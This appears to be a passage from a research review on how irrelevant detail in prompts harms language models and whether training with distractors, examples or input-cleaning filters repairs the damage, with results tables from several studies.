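Yang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. They compared clean problems with three levels of distraction and a mixture of levels. For two-step problems, the light level had at most two distractors, the medium level three or four, and the hard level five or more. The table shows the share of problems in which the model got every step right. The figures for problems with distractors are averages over all three levels.

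| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Light | 67.3% | 64.8% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Medium | 69.4% | 65.8% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Hard | 82.3% | 78.0% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Mixed | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.6% | 15.3% |

Distractors lowered the score of the model trained on clean problems by 46 points at familiar depths. Most of its failures came from using the wrong quantities, since it picked the right ones in only 41.3% of the problems with distractors. After any of the four kinds of training with distractors, the drop was between 2 and 5 points, as the distribution-shift explanation predicts.

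The model trained on strong distractors had the highest accuracy in every column, and the researchers conclude that strong distractors are best for training. But its advantage over the model trained on light distractors was slightly larger on clean problems (15 points) than on problems with distractors (13 points). Training on strong distractors seems to have made the model better at these problems in general, and training on light distractors was just as good at making it resistant to distractors. The paper doesn't explain why training on light and medium distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems.

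The resistance also extended to harder distractors than the model was trained on. The model trained on light distractors scored 60.6% on problems with hard ones, about 7 points below its score on clean problems. The model trained on hard distractors lost 6 points in the same comparison.

Training with distractors helped much less with longer problems. Across problems of 16 to 22 steps, about three quarters of the gain over clean training for the model trained on the mixture came from 16-step problems, which were only one step longer than the longest it had trained on. At 22 steps it scored 6.3%, compared with 6.0% after clean training. Most of the difficulty at that length came from the number of steps, because the model failed even on clean problems. A search in which a second model scored partial solutions raised the accuracy of the model trained on hard distractors from 18.6% to 24.2%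 on the longer problems.

### Familiar detail and ignored detail

Training on distractors makes them familiar to a model, but it can also teach the model to ignore them. Learning to ignore them could fix the errors they cause, whether or not those errors come from unfamiliarity. For instance, a model that copies words from irrelevant sentences could learn to stop, even if such sentences were common in its earlier training.

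A successful repair is therefore weak evidence for distribution shift. Suppose training would repair the harm 90% of the time if unfamiliarity were the cause and 80% of the time if something else were. A success would multiply the odds of unfamiliarity by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A failure would be stronger evidence because it would halve them (0.1/0.2). Models can also become more resistant to detail that remains unfamiliar. In one case, masking about ten attention heads recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy without any training.

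To separate the two effects, researchers can train one model on added text that is always useful and another on added text that is sometimes useless. Both models become familiar with added text, but only the second model's training rewards ignoring useless text. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, using the now long-outdated Llama-2-13B.

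The researchers trained one version of the model on questions alone, a second on questions with their top search result, and a third on questions with a top result, a low-ranked result or a passage for a different question, in equal shares. They used no more than about 1,600 training examples per dataset for each version, then tested all three with random passages.

| Score | Trained on questions alone, no passage in test | Trained on questions alone, random passage | Trained with top results, random passage | Trained with mixed passages, random passage |
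|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (single facts) | 34.1 | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA (several facts) | 42.2 | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 69.8 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

After training with mixed passages, the model did about as well with a random passage as the first version did without one. Training with top results made passages familiar but protected the model from irrelevant ones no better than training on questions alone, and on 2WikiMQA it protected it less. So the model needed training on passages it had to ignore. A defender of the distribution-shift explanation could fairly reply that a passage about the wrong subject was still unfamiliar to the second version, but then "unfamiliar" means almost the same as "not yet trained to ignore".

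Examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Llama-2-13B without fine-tuning scored 29.6 on Natural Questions when given no passages. When given a random passage, it scored 28.2 if the worked examples in its prompt contained no passages, and 17.2 if each example included a top search result. The examples with search results made the format more familiar, but the random passage then lowered the score much more, presumably because the examples showed the model that it should use passages.

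### New questions and new distractors

Yoran and colleagues trained models on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA, then tested them with random passages on two new sets of questions. On Bamboogle, which also requires several facts, the model trained with mixed passages scored 43.6, compared with 38.4 after training with top results and 29.8 after training on questions alone. On Fermi, a set of estimation problems, the corresponding scores were 27.6, 27.9 and 25.3. Training with top results therefore helped on both sets, and on Fermi it helped as much as training that included irrelevant passages. The sets are small, with 120 and 286 questions, and the distractors were the same kind as in training, so the results don't show whether resistance to one kind of irrelevant detail carries over to another.

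More recent work leaves much the same gap. Huynh and colleagues gave a vision-language model answer-consistency training, which helped on five benchmarks it hadn't trained on, even when the prompt named the relevant image. However, the distractors were always randomly chosen images. In GSM-DC, the test distractors have the same sentence patterns as the training distractors. A model could learn to handle these patterns without becoming any better at ignoring other kinds of irrelevant detail, such as a joke about DNA.

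Real prompts often contain several kinds of irrelevant text at once. *Lost in the Noise* reports that mixtures of random documents, unrelated chats and hard distractors lowered performance more than any single kind, even at the same total length. Mixtures with hard distractors did the most harm. Training with the paper's reward for finding useful information also improved results on clean questions, but the training data included clean examples.

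Other studies show more directly that models can learn to ignore text. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) describes a model that learned addition from examples surrounded by irrelevant passages of Shakespeare. Its accuracy on new sums fell only slightly as the share of irrelevant text increased. Since the passages were part of its training, this shows that the model learned to ignore them, but not that it could ignore other text.

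*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) uses a training method that pushes a model to ignore irrelevant text. Each prompt contains the target instruction, one to three decoy instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data. A separate marker identifies the instruction and data to use, and the correct output stays the same whatever decoys are present. Training penalizes a model that picks an instruction by its position or commanding tone. Researchers could test whether a model trained this way had learned a general rule by giving it decoys of an entirely new kind.

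Training on problems with irrelevant detail doesn't always recover most of the lost performance. In *Cutting Through the Noise*, irrelevant variables lowered models' performance on word problems by about 26% on average, and training on such problems improved it by about 8%. A partial recovery is hard to interpret, because the training may have been too short or the remaining loss may have a different cause.

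### Cleaning the input first

A model can also remove irrelevant detail before it solves a problem. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Noise*, altered school mathematics problems to resemble the messy input of real users. The noise harmed open models such as Llama and Qwen more than commercial ones. The researchers then had models filter out irrelevant details and restructure the key points before solving each problem. Instructions alone improved performance by 2% to 12%, training on examples by 4% to 13%, and reinforcement learning by 3% to 25%.

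Cleaning the input provides even less evidence about the cause than training does. Removing a sentence makes the input more familiar, but it also removes competition for attention and words the model might copy, so the benefit would be the same whether unfamiliarity, competition or copying had caused the harm.

A model can also write out a clean version of the input while the original noise stays in the prompt. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested this on problems that had extra characters inserted into their text. In one test, prompting a reasoning model to deal with the noisy characters before solving the problem raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%. The noise was still in the prompt, so strange input doesn't have to lead to a wrong answer, although the model could then work from its own, more ordinary text.

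Cleaning can remove useful information too. Yoran and colleagues tried a filter in which a small second model checked whether a passage supported the answer. If it didn't, the system answered without the passage. The filter removed nearly all the harm from random passages. But with top search results, it lowered the best score on 2WikiMQA from 56.0 to 39.9, because it also rejected passages that would have helped. The researchers examined cases in which the filter had rejected a helpful passage. In about half of them, the passage did support the answer and the second model had misclassified it. In at least a third of the rest, the passage had helped without stating the answer, probably because the main model combined it with facts it had learned in training.
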